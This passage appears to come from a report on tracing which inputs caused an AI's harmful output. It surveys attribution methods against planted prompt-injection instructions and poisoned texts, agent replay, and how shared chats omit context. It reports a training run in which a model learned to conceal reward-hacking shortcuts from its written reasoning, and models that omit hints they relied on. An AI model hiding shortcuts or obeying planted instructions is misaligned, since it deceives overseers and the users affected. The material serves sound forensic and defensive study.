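Findings about how readers judge a person's essay may not apply to a chatbot's reply, and none of these studies manipulated hidden inputs. Carro and Lagnado told participants what each party had contributed, and Nguyen and colleagues varied the case and the legal rules. A direct test would show three groups the same harmful transcript. One group would see only the messages, another would also read a warning that some inputs were missing, and a third would also see the system prompt or memory note that influenced the reply. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a warning alone makes people more cautious about blame.

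## Can the input that caused an output be identified from a full record?

An investigator with a *full record* (a stored copy of the whole context and output, with the model version and settings) knows what the model received, but still has to work out which inputs made a difference. Anyone who can run the same model can test this by changing the context, running the model again and comparing the outputs. This works well when someone has planted a blunt instruction in a long document, but less well when several inputs combined to produce the output or when chance played a large part.

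### Removing one part at a time

The simplest test is *leave-one-out* ablation. The investigator removes one part of the context, keeps everything else and measures how much less likely the output becomes:

score of a part = log P(output | whole context) − log P(output | context without that part)

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the recorded answer gives P, the chance of that exact answer. The investigator can calculate P by feeding the recorded answer back in, without waiting for the model to produce it again, which is especially useful for rare outputs. If each token in a 100-token answer has a 90% probability, P is only about 0.00003, so it is easier to work with logarithms.

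For the pharmacy customer whose old memory note lists only vitamin D, suppose the answer "Yes" has a probability of 60% with the whole context, 3% without the note and 50% without the leaflet. Using natural logarithms, the note scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.03), or about 3.0, and the leaflet scores about 0.2. A score of 0.69 means removing the part halves the probability. *ContextCite* (2024) counts a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability by at least a factor of two in either direction.

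Leave-one-out needs one extra run for each part of the context. A context with ten parts needs only ten extra runs, but a long report cut into short passages may need hundreds. A worse problem is that two parts both score near zero when either alone is enough to cause the output, as with the note and the web page in the earlier pharmacy example. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case, in which one text contains an instruction to output a certain release date and another states that date.

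Testing each part alone has the opposite weakness. It easily finds an instruction that works by itself but misses texts that work only together. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone is enough to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

### Removing many parts at random

ContextCite removes a random selection of parts on each run and records the probability of the original output. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

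logit P ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Logit P is log(P ÷ (1 − P)), xᵢ is 1 if part *i* was kept and 0 if it was removed, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ is the part's score. The fitting method, Lasso, sets most weights to zero. As *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains, this suits language models because a passage of output often depends on only a few sources, so the method can need fewer runs than there are parts. ContextCite uses 64 runs by default.

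Random removal helps with duplicates. Suppose a document contains five copies of a planted instruction and each has an even chance of removal. For any given copy, the other four are all removed in one run out of 16 on average, and its effect can be seen in those runs. But the equation adds up separate contributions, so it can't fully represent a rule such as "either of these is enough" or "this works only with that".

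### Searching long contexts for planted text

The *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory, handles combinations better. A part's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the probability of the output, averaged over every possible order of adding the parts to the context one by one. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of parts that programs have to sample them, and even sampling is slow when the context has hundreds of parts.

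TracLLM speeds this up by dividing the context into a handful of groups, scoring each, keeping the highest-scoring ones and splitting those in half, until single passages remain. It also averages only the largest increases for each group (the top 20%, for example), because a text that works only in combination with another has an effect only when the other is already present. Wang, Zou and colleagues proved that the search finds the responsible texts if the output requires either all of a certain set of texts or any one of them, and the user asks for at least as many texts as the set contains. The proof assumes that each combination of texts either always produces the output or never does, which is only approximately true of real models.

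AttnTrace, a later method from Wang and colleagues, avoids most of the repeated runs. As a model generates a token, it computes *attention weights*, numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation. AttnTrace scores a passage by averaging the five highest weights among its tokens. Attention tends to be split among several copies of an instruction, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results.

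The researchers compared these methods on two kinds of attack. In the first, they inserted the same instruction five times into documents that averaged about 11,000 words and were split into 100-word passages. In the second, they planted five false texts in a database from which the software retrieved 50. Each method returned its top suspects, usually five. Precision is the share of suspects that contained planted text, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method found.

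| Method | Instructions: precision | Instructions: recall | Seconds | False texts: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
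| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

Leave-one-out does badly here largely because the test consists of duplicates. Testing each passage alone does very well for the same reason, and it takes almost no compute. An investigator who suspects one blunt instruction could reasonably start with this method and use the slower ones only if it finds nothing.

When Wang and colleagues planted two texts that worked only in combination, TracLLM and AttnTrace both found nearly all of them, with recall of at least 0.91. Precision was about 0.4, close to the highest possible with five texts flagged and only two planted.

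A high attention weight doesn't prove that a passage changed the output, so the researchers also deleted the suspected passages and ran the model again. In a test with three copies of an instruction, this reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. They also tried AttnTrace on a real 18,350-word paper that contained a hidden request for praise and that GPT-4o-mini had recommended accepting. AttnTrace ranked the segment with the request first, in 36 seconds.

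In all these tests, the researchers knew that the documents contained planted text. In a real dispute nobody knows whether a document does, and the tools return their top-ranked passages even if nothing was planted. Wang and colleagues therefore tried passing AttnTrace's top three passages to DataSentinel, a program that detects injected instructions. DataSentinel had wrongly flagged every clean document when given the whole text. When given only the three passages, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, though it missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

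The formulas in both papers also leave out the system prompt for simplicity. An investigator would need to test it too, because a search of documents alone would not have found the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts.

### Finding the decision in an agent's run

An agent may take dozens of steps between a request and a harmful result, each with a slightly different context. An investigator has to find the step where the error occurred before asking which input mattered. Language models are poor at finding that step when they only read the log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy at naming the faulty step on the Who&When test was about 14%.

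Shah's program reruns the agent instead. It treats the run as a causal model in which each action depends on everything the agent had received by then, and each tool result depends on the action before it. The record must contain the exact system prompt, tool descriptions and message history at every step. The user also supplies a rule for scoring the outcome, such as 1 if the agent issued an improper refund and 0 if it didn't.

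The program can then go to a chosen step and sample the agent's action again, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier context or switch to another model. The agent continues from the changed step. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, so the program repeats the process many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

The basic test is redrawing, in which the agent decides again with the same context and model. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the original decision at that step mattered.

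In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message containing a planted demand for a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, pays out the money, and sends the customer a courteous message. Suppose redrawing either the lookup or the decision leaves 40% of runs ending in a refund, while redrawing either of the last two steps leaves 100%. The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, but only because restarting from the lookup makes the agent decide again too.

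Shah resolves this with a *point-of-commitment* rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. In the example, that step is the decision to refund. Deciding again could still have prevented the refund, but after that the outcome was settled, so the rule doesn't blame the step that issued the refund, which only carried out the decision.

Redrawing a decision measures how much the outcome depended on chance, but it doesn't by itself identify the input responsible. If the planted message leads the agent to issue a refund every time, redrawing never changes the outcome, so the rule identifies no decisive step. The investigator then has to edit the message and rerun the agent. A message that works every time is stronger grounds for blaming its author, and whoever let the agent act on such messages, than one that worked once by chance.

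*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to stop attacks as they happen. Before an agent uses a tool, the software repeats the step with the outside content rewritten to weaken any commands while keeping the facts. If the agent no longer makes the same tool call, the content was probably controlling it. This defense blocked every attack in a fixed set and reduced useful work by about 3%. Attackers who could adapt to it still succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The comparison is less informative when the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in the content, for example by telling it to complete the to-do list in a file.

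Shah has so far tested the accuracy of Causal Agent Replay only on small synthetic models with known causes. In one, the second of three steps decided the outcome, and the program correctly identified it. This is a sensible first check, but real agents have longer histories and less clear-cut causes. The program also can't safely rerun tools that have real-world effects. For example, rerunning a refund would send the money again.

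*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic tasks, including programming and medical web searches. The software asks a language model for up to three corrected versions of a step and checks whether any of them turns failure into success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. However, on three of the four sets of tasks, it predicted the result of the correction instead of fully running it.

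A successful repair is also weaker evidence than it looks that the changed step caused the failure, because changing a late step can often make up for an earlier mistake. On the programming tasks, where the software did rerun the code, it repaired 41.2% of failures. Having the model revise its whole answer, without finding the faulty step, repaired 80.3%.

### Dividing a failure between two causes

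Sometimes no single step or input is decisive. In Shah's second synthetic model, the outcome is bad only if the first two of three steps both go wrong. Shah gives the exact total effect of the steps as 1 − q² = 0.91, which implies that each of those two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn (q = 0.3).

The Shapley value for the first step can be calculated from the failure rates. If the program keeps both faulty steps from the original run, failure is certain. If it keeps one and redraws the other, failure occurs 30% of the time, and if it redraws both, failure occurs 9% of the time. Keeping the first step therefore adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 to the probability of failure when the second is redrawn, and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 when the second is kept. The Shapley value is the average of these, 0.455, and is the same for the second step. Shah's program, which samples the possible orders, estimated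 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about zero for the third.

Testing the steps one at a time and adding their effects would overcount. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and cuts failures from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second cuts them to 30%, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, but the two steps together can't account for more than 0.91.

The shares add up to the whole under the Shapley value but not under Chockler and Halpern's responsibility measure, 1/(1 + *k*), and the two measures can give quite different results for the same facts. The table assumes that the pharmacy assistant's wrong answer is certain when its cause is present and impossible otherwise. It measures leave-one-out as a plain drop in probability.

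| How the note and the web page worked | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | 1/(1 + *k*), each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer needed both | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Either was enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value is the same in both rows, so an investigator can't use it to determine whether correcting the note alone would have protected the customer. Leave-one-out can be used for this, but in the second row it makes both inputs seem blameless. An investigator who reports only one of these numbers leaves out important information.

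Choosing a measure is also partly a choice about blame. If ten parties each made a necessary contribution to a harm, the Shapley value gives each a tenth. That suits a court dividing damages, since the shares have to add up to the total. But it understates each party's ability to prevent the harm, whereas 1/(1 + *k*) gives each of them 1 because any one of them could have prevented it.

Shapley values also depend on how the investigator divides the context. If the pharmacy's system prompt and a web page are both necessary, each gets half. If the investigator splits the prompt into two paragraphs, both necessary, each of the three parts gets a third, and the pharmacy's share rises to two-thirds. A party to a dispute could therefore argue for whichever division favours it. Investigators should fix the division before running the test and check whether the conclusion changes under another reasonable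 division.

### Two questions about the same action

The question "What caused this action?" can also mean several things. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's customer service agent that cancels a reservation. An auditor who asks which policy governed the cancellation should be directed to a rule about passenger numbers near the start of the record, while one who asks where the reservation number came from should be directed to the customer's request. Both answers are correct, but a single ranking of "important inputs" would not show which input answers which question.

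The two questions also call for different experiments. An investigator can test the policy's influence by removing the rule and checking whether the agent still cancels. They can test where the number came from by changing it in the customer's request and checking whether the agent cancels a different booking. The second test is more useful if the agent cancelled the wrong person's flight, because the agent may have followed the policy correctly with a number the customer mistyped.

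Liu and colleagues built A3Bench, a test with 1,396 auditing questions, from simulated agent runs. The questions cover policies, the sources of values, how a failure spread, and where unsafe behavior began. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the questions they both examined.

The researchers' own system uses three small models that anyone can download. Each model compares the agent's action with an alternative that leaves out the detail in question, such as going ahead without committing to that reservation number. It calculates how sensitive the choice between the two is to each piece of the history and gives extra weight to pieces related to the auditor's question. If the three models agree on a source, the system accepts it. Otherwise, another language model chooses among their leading candidates.

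On 1,041 questions held back for testing, the system named the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models tested, named it 60.4% of the time by reading the record, and GPT-4.1 did so 57.1% of the time. Newer models may do better. The system's lead over Claude is about 42 questions, and it got more than a third wrong, so its answers are suggestions for a person to check. Leave-one-out and ContextCite, run on the same small models without the auditor's question, ranked the correct source first only 32% to 45% of the time.

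In another experiment, Liu and colleagues changed the type of question but kept the run and the action the same. They scored each ranking as one divided by the position of the correct source, so first place earns 1 and second place 0.5. The average score was 0.671 with the original question. After the switch, it fell to 0.355 measured against the original question's source, but was 0.695 against the new question's source. The rankings followed the question asked, so an investigator should expect a vague question to produce an imprecise ranking.

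A3Bench counts an answer as correct if it identifies where the basis for an action first appears in the record. A correct answer doesn't prove that the passage influenced the model. An agent might cancel a booking because the customer insisted, without using the policy in its context that allows the cancellation. Liu and colleagues say that their results do not establish causes inside the model or assign responsibility to anyone.

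### Asking the model

Asking the model why it gave an answer would take much less work. Many people did this with Grok in May 2025, when it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that, by Grok's account, its system prompt told it to treat the claim as real and reflect it "even if the query is unrelated". Such an instruction would explain the replies very well, but xAI did not disclose how the employee had changed the bot, so outsiders had nothing to check the account against.

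In February, Grok's replies to users had correctly described the instruction on Musk and Trump, and an xAI engineer then confirmed it. The two cases suggest that a model's report of its instructions is a good lead but not proof.

Repeating an instruction is also easier than explaining an answer. The system prompt is in the context, so the model can copy it, much as ChatGPT printed its summary of Simon Willison's chats. If a model gives the same wording in several fresh conversations, before any news coverage could have reached it through a search, the text is probably real. To explain an answer, the model would have to identify which parts of its context changed the output, and quoting the prompt accurately doesn't show that it can. The investigator would still have to remove the line and see whether the replies change.

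In the tests of planted instructions, Wang, Zou and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to cite the passages that supported its answer. Only 22% of the passages it cited contained the planted instruction, compared with 94% for TracLLM. Llama did better with false texts, at 68%, perhaps because a false statement looks more like evidence for the answer than a command does. An agent's explanation is least reliable when an attacker controls the agent, which is also when an investigator most needs it. He and colleagues warn that such an agent can invent a justification for what it did.

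The reasoning that many current models write out before they answer can omit inputs that influenced the answer, even though it might seem more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain wrong answer. If the model follows the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the approach to an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which irrelevant features of the prompt swayed models that never mentioned them. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged some types of hint as rarely as 25% of the time.

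*Why Models Know But Don't Say* also compares the reasoning with the final answer. It builds on a keyword search in *Lie to Me*, which found that 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. A user who reads only the answer will often see no sign of an input that the reasoning mentions. This gap is a strong argument for including the reasoning in the record, since providers often withhold it or show only a summary. The keyword count has limits, though, because a model can mention a hint without relying on it.

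*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains how a model's written reasoning can look sensible and still mislead. Ideally, the prompt affects the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. But the prompt can also influence the answer directly, and then the reasoning is plausible but doesn't determine the answer. One can check for this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the written steps probably didn't produce it.

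Training can also make models less open about what they are doing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

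Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. This was a small run and not part of any released model, so 36.4% isn't an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon. But it shows that the same kind of reasoning text can be decent evidence from one model and poor evidence from another, depending on how the company trained them.

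Some diagnostic tools depend on this text. In *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), after a user complains, a language model reads the agent's record and identifies the faulty source, such as an outdated database entry. It relies mainly on phrases in the agent's reasoning like "According to the KB" (the knowledge base). The tool identified the right step in 72.7% of cases on a set of 60 synthetic records. On real records, it would do worse wherever the agent relied on a source without naming it.

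If an agent writes in its reasoning that it relied on a particular input, such as the memory note, the investigator's next step is to remove that input and run the agent again. An input the agent didn't mention still needs testing, because the omission is only weak evidence that the input had no effect.

### When the record is complete but the test falls short

Redundant causes remain a problem even for the better methods. Investigators can remove parts in combination, but ten parts allow 1,024 combinations and 30 allow more than a billion, so they have to choose which to try and can miss the right one. They can improve their chances by first looking for parts that make the same claim, such as a memory note and a web page that both suggest ibuprofen is safe, and removing those together.

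Chance variation makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time with a certain instruction and 10% without it. An investigator would need about 200 runs with the instruction and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always pick the most likely token, but Shah notes that models on shared servers can still give different results because the order of the arithmetic depends on how many requests the server handles at once. Some current models don't let users set the temperature. Causal Agent Replay therefore reports how often a rerun matches the recorded actions. A small model running alone with a fixed random seed did reproduce its runs exactly.

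The probabilities in the leave-one-out formula avoid much of this sampling, but many commercial services don't provide them. TracLLM can instead compare the wording of each new output with that of the original. This works without those probabilities, but it measures similarity of text, and two answers with opposite conclusions, such as "safe" and "not safe", can share most of their words.

The original model may also be unavailable. In the LessWrong discussion *is gemini 3 scheming in the wild*, a commenter tried to reproduce a result but had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google had retired Gemini 3 Pro. The older model may still have been at fault even if the newer one behaves well. The same failure in both would be better evidence that the context was the problem, though two versions from one company can easily share a weakness.

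People without access to a model can use a different one as a stand-in to trace its outputs, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to trace the outputs of GPT-5 and found 92% of the planted passages, about as many as when Llama traced its own outputs. Deleting the passages Llama identified cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero. But *AttriBoT* (2024), which looks for ways to approximate leave-one-out with less computation, found that smaller stand-ins gave results less faithful to the original model's. Liu and colleagues found that a stand-in's tendency to choose the same actions as the original poorly predicted how well it identified sources.

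These results are consistent if a blunt instruction strongly affects almost any model, while subtler influences are specific to one model. A stand-in can then find a planted command but may miss an unusual sensitivity in the original, such as one to a blank space at the end of a message. Because the stand-in always ranks some input first, an investigation could cast suspicion on that input's author and miss a defect in the original model, letting its provider escape blame. Giving the same context to several models is a partial safeguard. If only the original produces the harmful output, its provider bears more of the blame.

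No method can select an input that the record doesn't contain. If the pharmacy's record omits the customer's memory note, a program will still rank the remaining parts, and may put the web page or the leaflet first. One warning sign is an output that is very improbable given the whole recorded context, since a missing input may have made it likely. But rare outputs also occur by chance, and a misleading web page could make the answer likely enough that nobody would look for the note.

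## What should users and readers of shared conversations be shown?

Most people who argue about a conversation have no full record and can't rerun the model, so they depend on what the product displays. A user needs to see the actual memory, file or transcript that may be wrong, while a reader of a shared link mainly needs to know what kinds of input are missing and who wrote them, since the contents may be private.

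### What the products show now

ChatGPT may show a Sources panel below an answer that used personal information. According to OpenAI, the panel can list items such as a past chat, a saved memory or a connected email, which the user can often open. That could be enough to find an outdated memory. But the panel covers only personalization and "may not show every factor". The user can also delete a memory from the panel, so copying its text first would preserve it for a complaint.

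According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude shows a search of past chats as a tool call and adds citations that link to the old conversations. Users can read every saved memory in the settings, but the page doesn't mention any sign that a particular answer used one.

Gemini puts small icons for Gmail, Photos, YouTube or Search beside text based on those sources, and PPC Land reports that users can tap an icon to open the underlying material. Google's *Personal Intelligence* promises only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain the information it used". Microsoft promises more for Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose citations and Sources list are supposed to give "complete visibility into the sources Copilot referenced".

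Someone who opens a shared link sees little of this. The rules below come from OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* and *Public links for shared chats*, and help pages from Google and Microsoft.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest part a user can share | One response | The whole chat so far | One prompt and response | One response and its prompt |
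| Files | Images and uploaded files can appear | Public links omit attached files | Uploaded images appear | Referenced files open only for people with permission |
| Other inputs | Links omit memory sources | Links omit raw data from connected tools | Link shows the name of a custom persona (a "Gem"); its instructions are optional | Referenced emails and meetings open only for people with permission |
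| Can a reader continue the chat? | Yes, in a private copy | Not from a public link | Yes, unless it used a Gem | Yes, in a private copy |

None of these help pages describes a notice telling readers what a link leaves out. Microsoft includes the prompt with a shared response so that recipients have "the context needed to understand the answer", but one prompt is often not enough when earlier messages shaped the answer.

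The content of a shared link can also change. The owner of a personal ChatGPT link can update it to include newer messages, and links within a company's workspace can update automatically. So two people arguing about the same link may have read different versions.

Some readers of the "please die" conversation suspected that the student had used a Gem. Under Google's rules, nobody else can continue a shared Gem chat, yet other people did continue the student's. If the rules were the same in November 2024, he probably hadn't used a Gem. The help page with these rules dates from roughly that time, since it still mentions Gemini Advanced, a subscription Google was selling then. The rules don't help test the other theories, such as an instruction in a document.

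### Why a displayed source need not be a cause

A product can build a source list from everything its software retrieved, from passages the model cites, or from a search for supporting pages after the model has answered. None of these methods tests whether removing a source would change the answer.

A list of everything retrieved will include passages that made no difference to the answer. Citations the model chooses depend on its own account of its answer, which can be poor, as the tests of planted instructions showed. Pages found after the answer was written can't have caused it, even if they fully support it.

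Suppose the pharmacy's assistant says yes to ibuprofen because of the old vitamin D note, and the software then attaches a medical page that agrees. A reader would naturally blame the page's author, who had no influence on the answer. A list of the sources the assistant "referenced" could also be accurate but omit the cause, if a planted email changed the answer without being mentioned in it. A heading such as "Material the model received" would be more accurate than "Sources", provided the software listed all of that material.

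Gemini users can roughly test whether personal information affected an answer by selecting "Try without personalization", which regenerates the answer without that information. As with ChatGPT's temporary chats, they have to compare several answers generated with personalization and several without. The test can't identify which piece of information mattered, because it removes all of it at once. Google also warns that earlier messages stay in the context when a user turns personalization off partway through a chat. An earlier reply that repeated a personal detail could therefore spoil the comparison.

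### Do source lists improve people's judgment?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from an imaginary assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it gave an explanation, and whether it supplied three links. The table gives the share of participants who submitted Theta's answer as their own.

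| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave answers without links or explanations, people followed the wrong ones more often than the right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Links made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Even with links, about two-thirds of people accepted the wrong answers. Links also raised participants' average confidence when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

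Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Part of that gap may be due to differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a product with worse links would probably help less.

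In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five, and some were shown random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but random ones raised it less than relevant ones, and five raised it no more than one. Participants checked the citations (measured as holding the mouse over them) on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Answers whose random citations they checked scored 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations, so random citations raised trust mainly among people who didn't check them.

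In both experiments, the links played no part in producing the answers. Ding and colleagues found their links by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, and Kim and colleagues attached links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, to text written by ChatGPT. The results are good evidence of how people react to links that appear to support an answer. Neither team asked participants whom they would blame for a wrong answer, and a list of memories or files might affect people differently. Still, if so few people open a source, a product should show the most important fact in plain view, such as the date of the memory it used.

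### Notices of what is missing

The simplest addition to a shared conversation is an *omission notice*, a list of the kinds of input that the conversation included but the link doesn't show. Two smaller products already have partial versions. AI Studio, from the web-hosting company SiteGround, shows readers a placeholder such as "1 file uploaded" instead of the file and its name. SiteGround's *What happens to files and connected accounts when you share a chat* adds that anyone who continues the chat is warned that it contains context from the original author's connected accounts. Percy Chat, another assistant, shows readers how many attachments it withheld, according to Rufrano's *Sharing a chat with a link*. A notice that also covers memories, custom personas, system prompts and deleted messages is only a proposal.

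Such a notice would settle arguments over whether a given kind of hidden input was present. In the Gemini case, a line reading "no custom persona, no files, no deleted messages" would have ended much of the speculation within a day, if readers trusted Google to make it accurate.

Listing the hidden inputs to a shared conversation would reveal some private facts, since even "connected account: health records" discloses something about the user. Broad categories reduce this risk, and a preview would let the user decide whether to share. But users shouldn't be able to remove individual lines, because a hoaxer would remove the one that explained the output.

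Readers might also make too much of a notice. Suppose memory is present in 80% of ordinary chats and in 90% of chats where a hidden instruction caused a bad answer. A reader who already thought a hidden instruction was 75% likely to be the cause should raise that estimate only to 77% after seeing "memory present". A line about a custom persona would be much stronger evidence if few ordinary chats use one. The notice should also distinguish "none" from "not recorded", or readers will assume that an unrecorded input was absent.

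### Labels for who wrote what

Provenance labels could show readers as well as models who wrote a hidden input, which an omission notice doesn't do. They would settle disputes over whether the user wrote the decisive words, as when a "Summarize with AI" button fills in a message and the transcript attributes it to the user. A label such as "filled in by a link" would show that the user didn't write the message, though naming the website would reveal where the user had been browsing.

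*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) proposes something similar for memories. Each entry would carry a note of its origin, such as "summarized from our conversation", and the chat would show when a memory influenced a response. Labeling the origin is straightforward if the software keeps track of where entries come from. Showing influence would require testing whether the memory changed the response, since the software can insert a memory that has no effect.

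A label that names one author can mislead when two contributed to the text. If software turns a customer's tentative remark into a firm statement, the label "from the user" makes her responsible for a certainty she never expressed. The label "User's remark, rewritten by software" would be fairer, with a link to the original remark for her own use.

### Recordings and files as the model received them

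For spoken messages, a product could mark the transcript as approximate and put a play button beside it. The recording would settle many disputes over whether the user actually said "fifteen" or the recogniser got the number wrong. OpenAI already keeps dictation audio, so it could offer playback to the user. Sharing the recording is riskier because it reveals the user's voice and may include other people in the room. A shared link could show the "approximate" mark without the audio, and the user could release a short clip if a dispute arises.

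Playback could still mislead listeners who have just read the transcript, because they may hear what they expect. The product could hide the text until they have listened once. A clear recording also doesn't prove that a voice model interpreted the speech correctly.

For files, the corresponding design is a button that opens the extracted text or reduced image the model received. This would show whether software had mixed up a leaflet's columns or passed on an instruction in white text. Under current sharing rules, readers see the original file at best. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, for example, indicates that only invited readers in the sharer's organisation can see attached files.

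Extracted text can reveal more than the visible page, such as names in an invisible text layer that someone had covered in the page image. Users should therefore see the extracted text before sharing it and choose which passages to include. The product must also save the text when the model receives it. If it extracts the text again when someone clicks to view it, newer software may no longer make the original error, and the user's complaint will seem unfounded. These displays and audio playback in shared links are both proposals, and the four companies' sharing rules describe neither.

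### Alerts when software saves a memory

ChatGPT saves most memories without users asking it to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) searched for phrases telling ChatGPT to remember something and found none for 96% of memory entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates. An alert when ChatGPT saves a memory would let users correct it while they still remember what they said.

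Claude has an alert of this kind for sensitive topics. By default, it doesn't save information about subjects such as health or religion. If a user turns on saving for these subjects, a notice appears each time Claude saves something about them. Old versions of the mobile app can't show the notice, so Claude doesn't save information about these subjects there.

This would probably catch the pharmacy customer's note about her tablets, which concerns her health, but would probably miss a planted instruction to treat a software company as a trusted source, since a business preference isn't on Anthropic's list of sensitive topics. An alert for any memory that comes from a link, file or web page would catch that instruction too.

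Alerting users to a memory would help settle whether they could have known about it. An alert exposes little, though someone nearby might read it on the screen. The greater danger is that companies will use alerts to shift blame. A user who gets ten a day will stop reading them. A deployer could later argue that she approved a memory by ignoring the alert, but ignoring an alert shouldn't count as confirming a medical fact recorded in the memory.

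### Signed copies

None of the displays so far prevents someone from editing a screenshot. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, propose a shared copy that both the provider and the user sign digitally. It relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text, which changes if anyone alters a single character. For a conversation with two exchanges, the chain works like this:

h₁ = Hash(0, question 1, answer 1, details)

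h₂ = Hash(h₁, question 2, answer 2, details)

The details include the model's settings, the time and information about any files. Because the second hash, h₂, contains the first, h₁, changing the first answer changes both. The provider and the user sign the last hash, and a reader's software recomputes the chain and checks that the signatures match the result. If someone has changed, removed or reordered an exchange since the signing, the check fails.

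In the prototype, creating a copy took about 1.5 milliseconds with text of realistic length, as did checking it. These times exclude network delays, but computation is not the main obstacle.

A signed copy would show whether a screenshot matches what the provider recorded, but not whether the conversation is complete. Before signing, the software rebuilds the chain from only the exchanges the user selected, with no connection to the others. A user could therefore leave out the message that provoked an insult and share a copy that passes every check. The chain also leaves out memories, system prompts and retrieved pages. Readers who see a "verified" badge may assume nothing is missing, which could make a selective copy more misleading than an ordinary screenshot.

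One remedy would be to sign the total number of exchanges and the omission notice together. Xing and colleagues' design doesn't include this. Their security analysis also doesn't cover malicious collusion between a provider and a user, so the two might be able to produce a false copy that passes verification.

The signature also creates a privacy risk, because the signer of a verified copy can't claim it is fake, as someone could with a leaked screenshot. That is useful in court but dangerous for a person whose employer or partner pressured them into sharing.

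### One shared conversation, before and after

In another invented version of the pharmacy case, the customer takes a blood thinner. She asks by voice whether she can take ibuprofen with her tablets, and the assistant says yes. She shares that one exchange with her partner.

| Part of the conversation | Link today | Link with the proposed displays |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Text only | "Spoken; transcript approximate" |
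| Earlier messages | Nothing | "6 messages not shared" |
| Leaflet | Nothing | "1 file not shown" |
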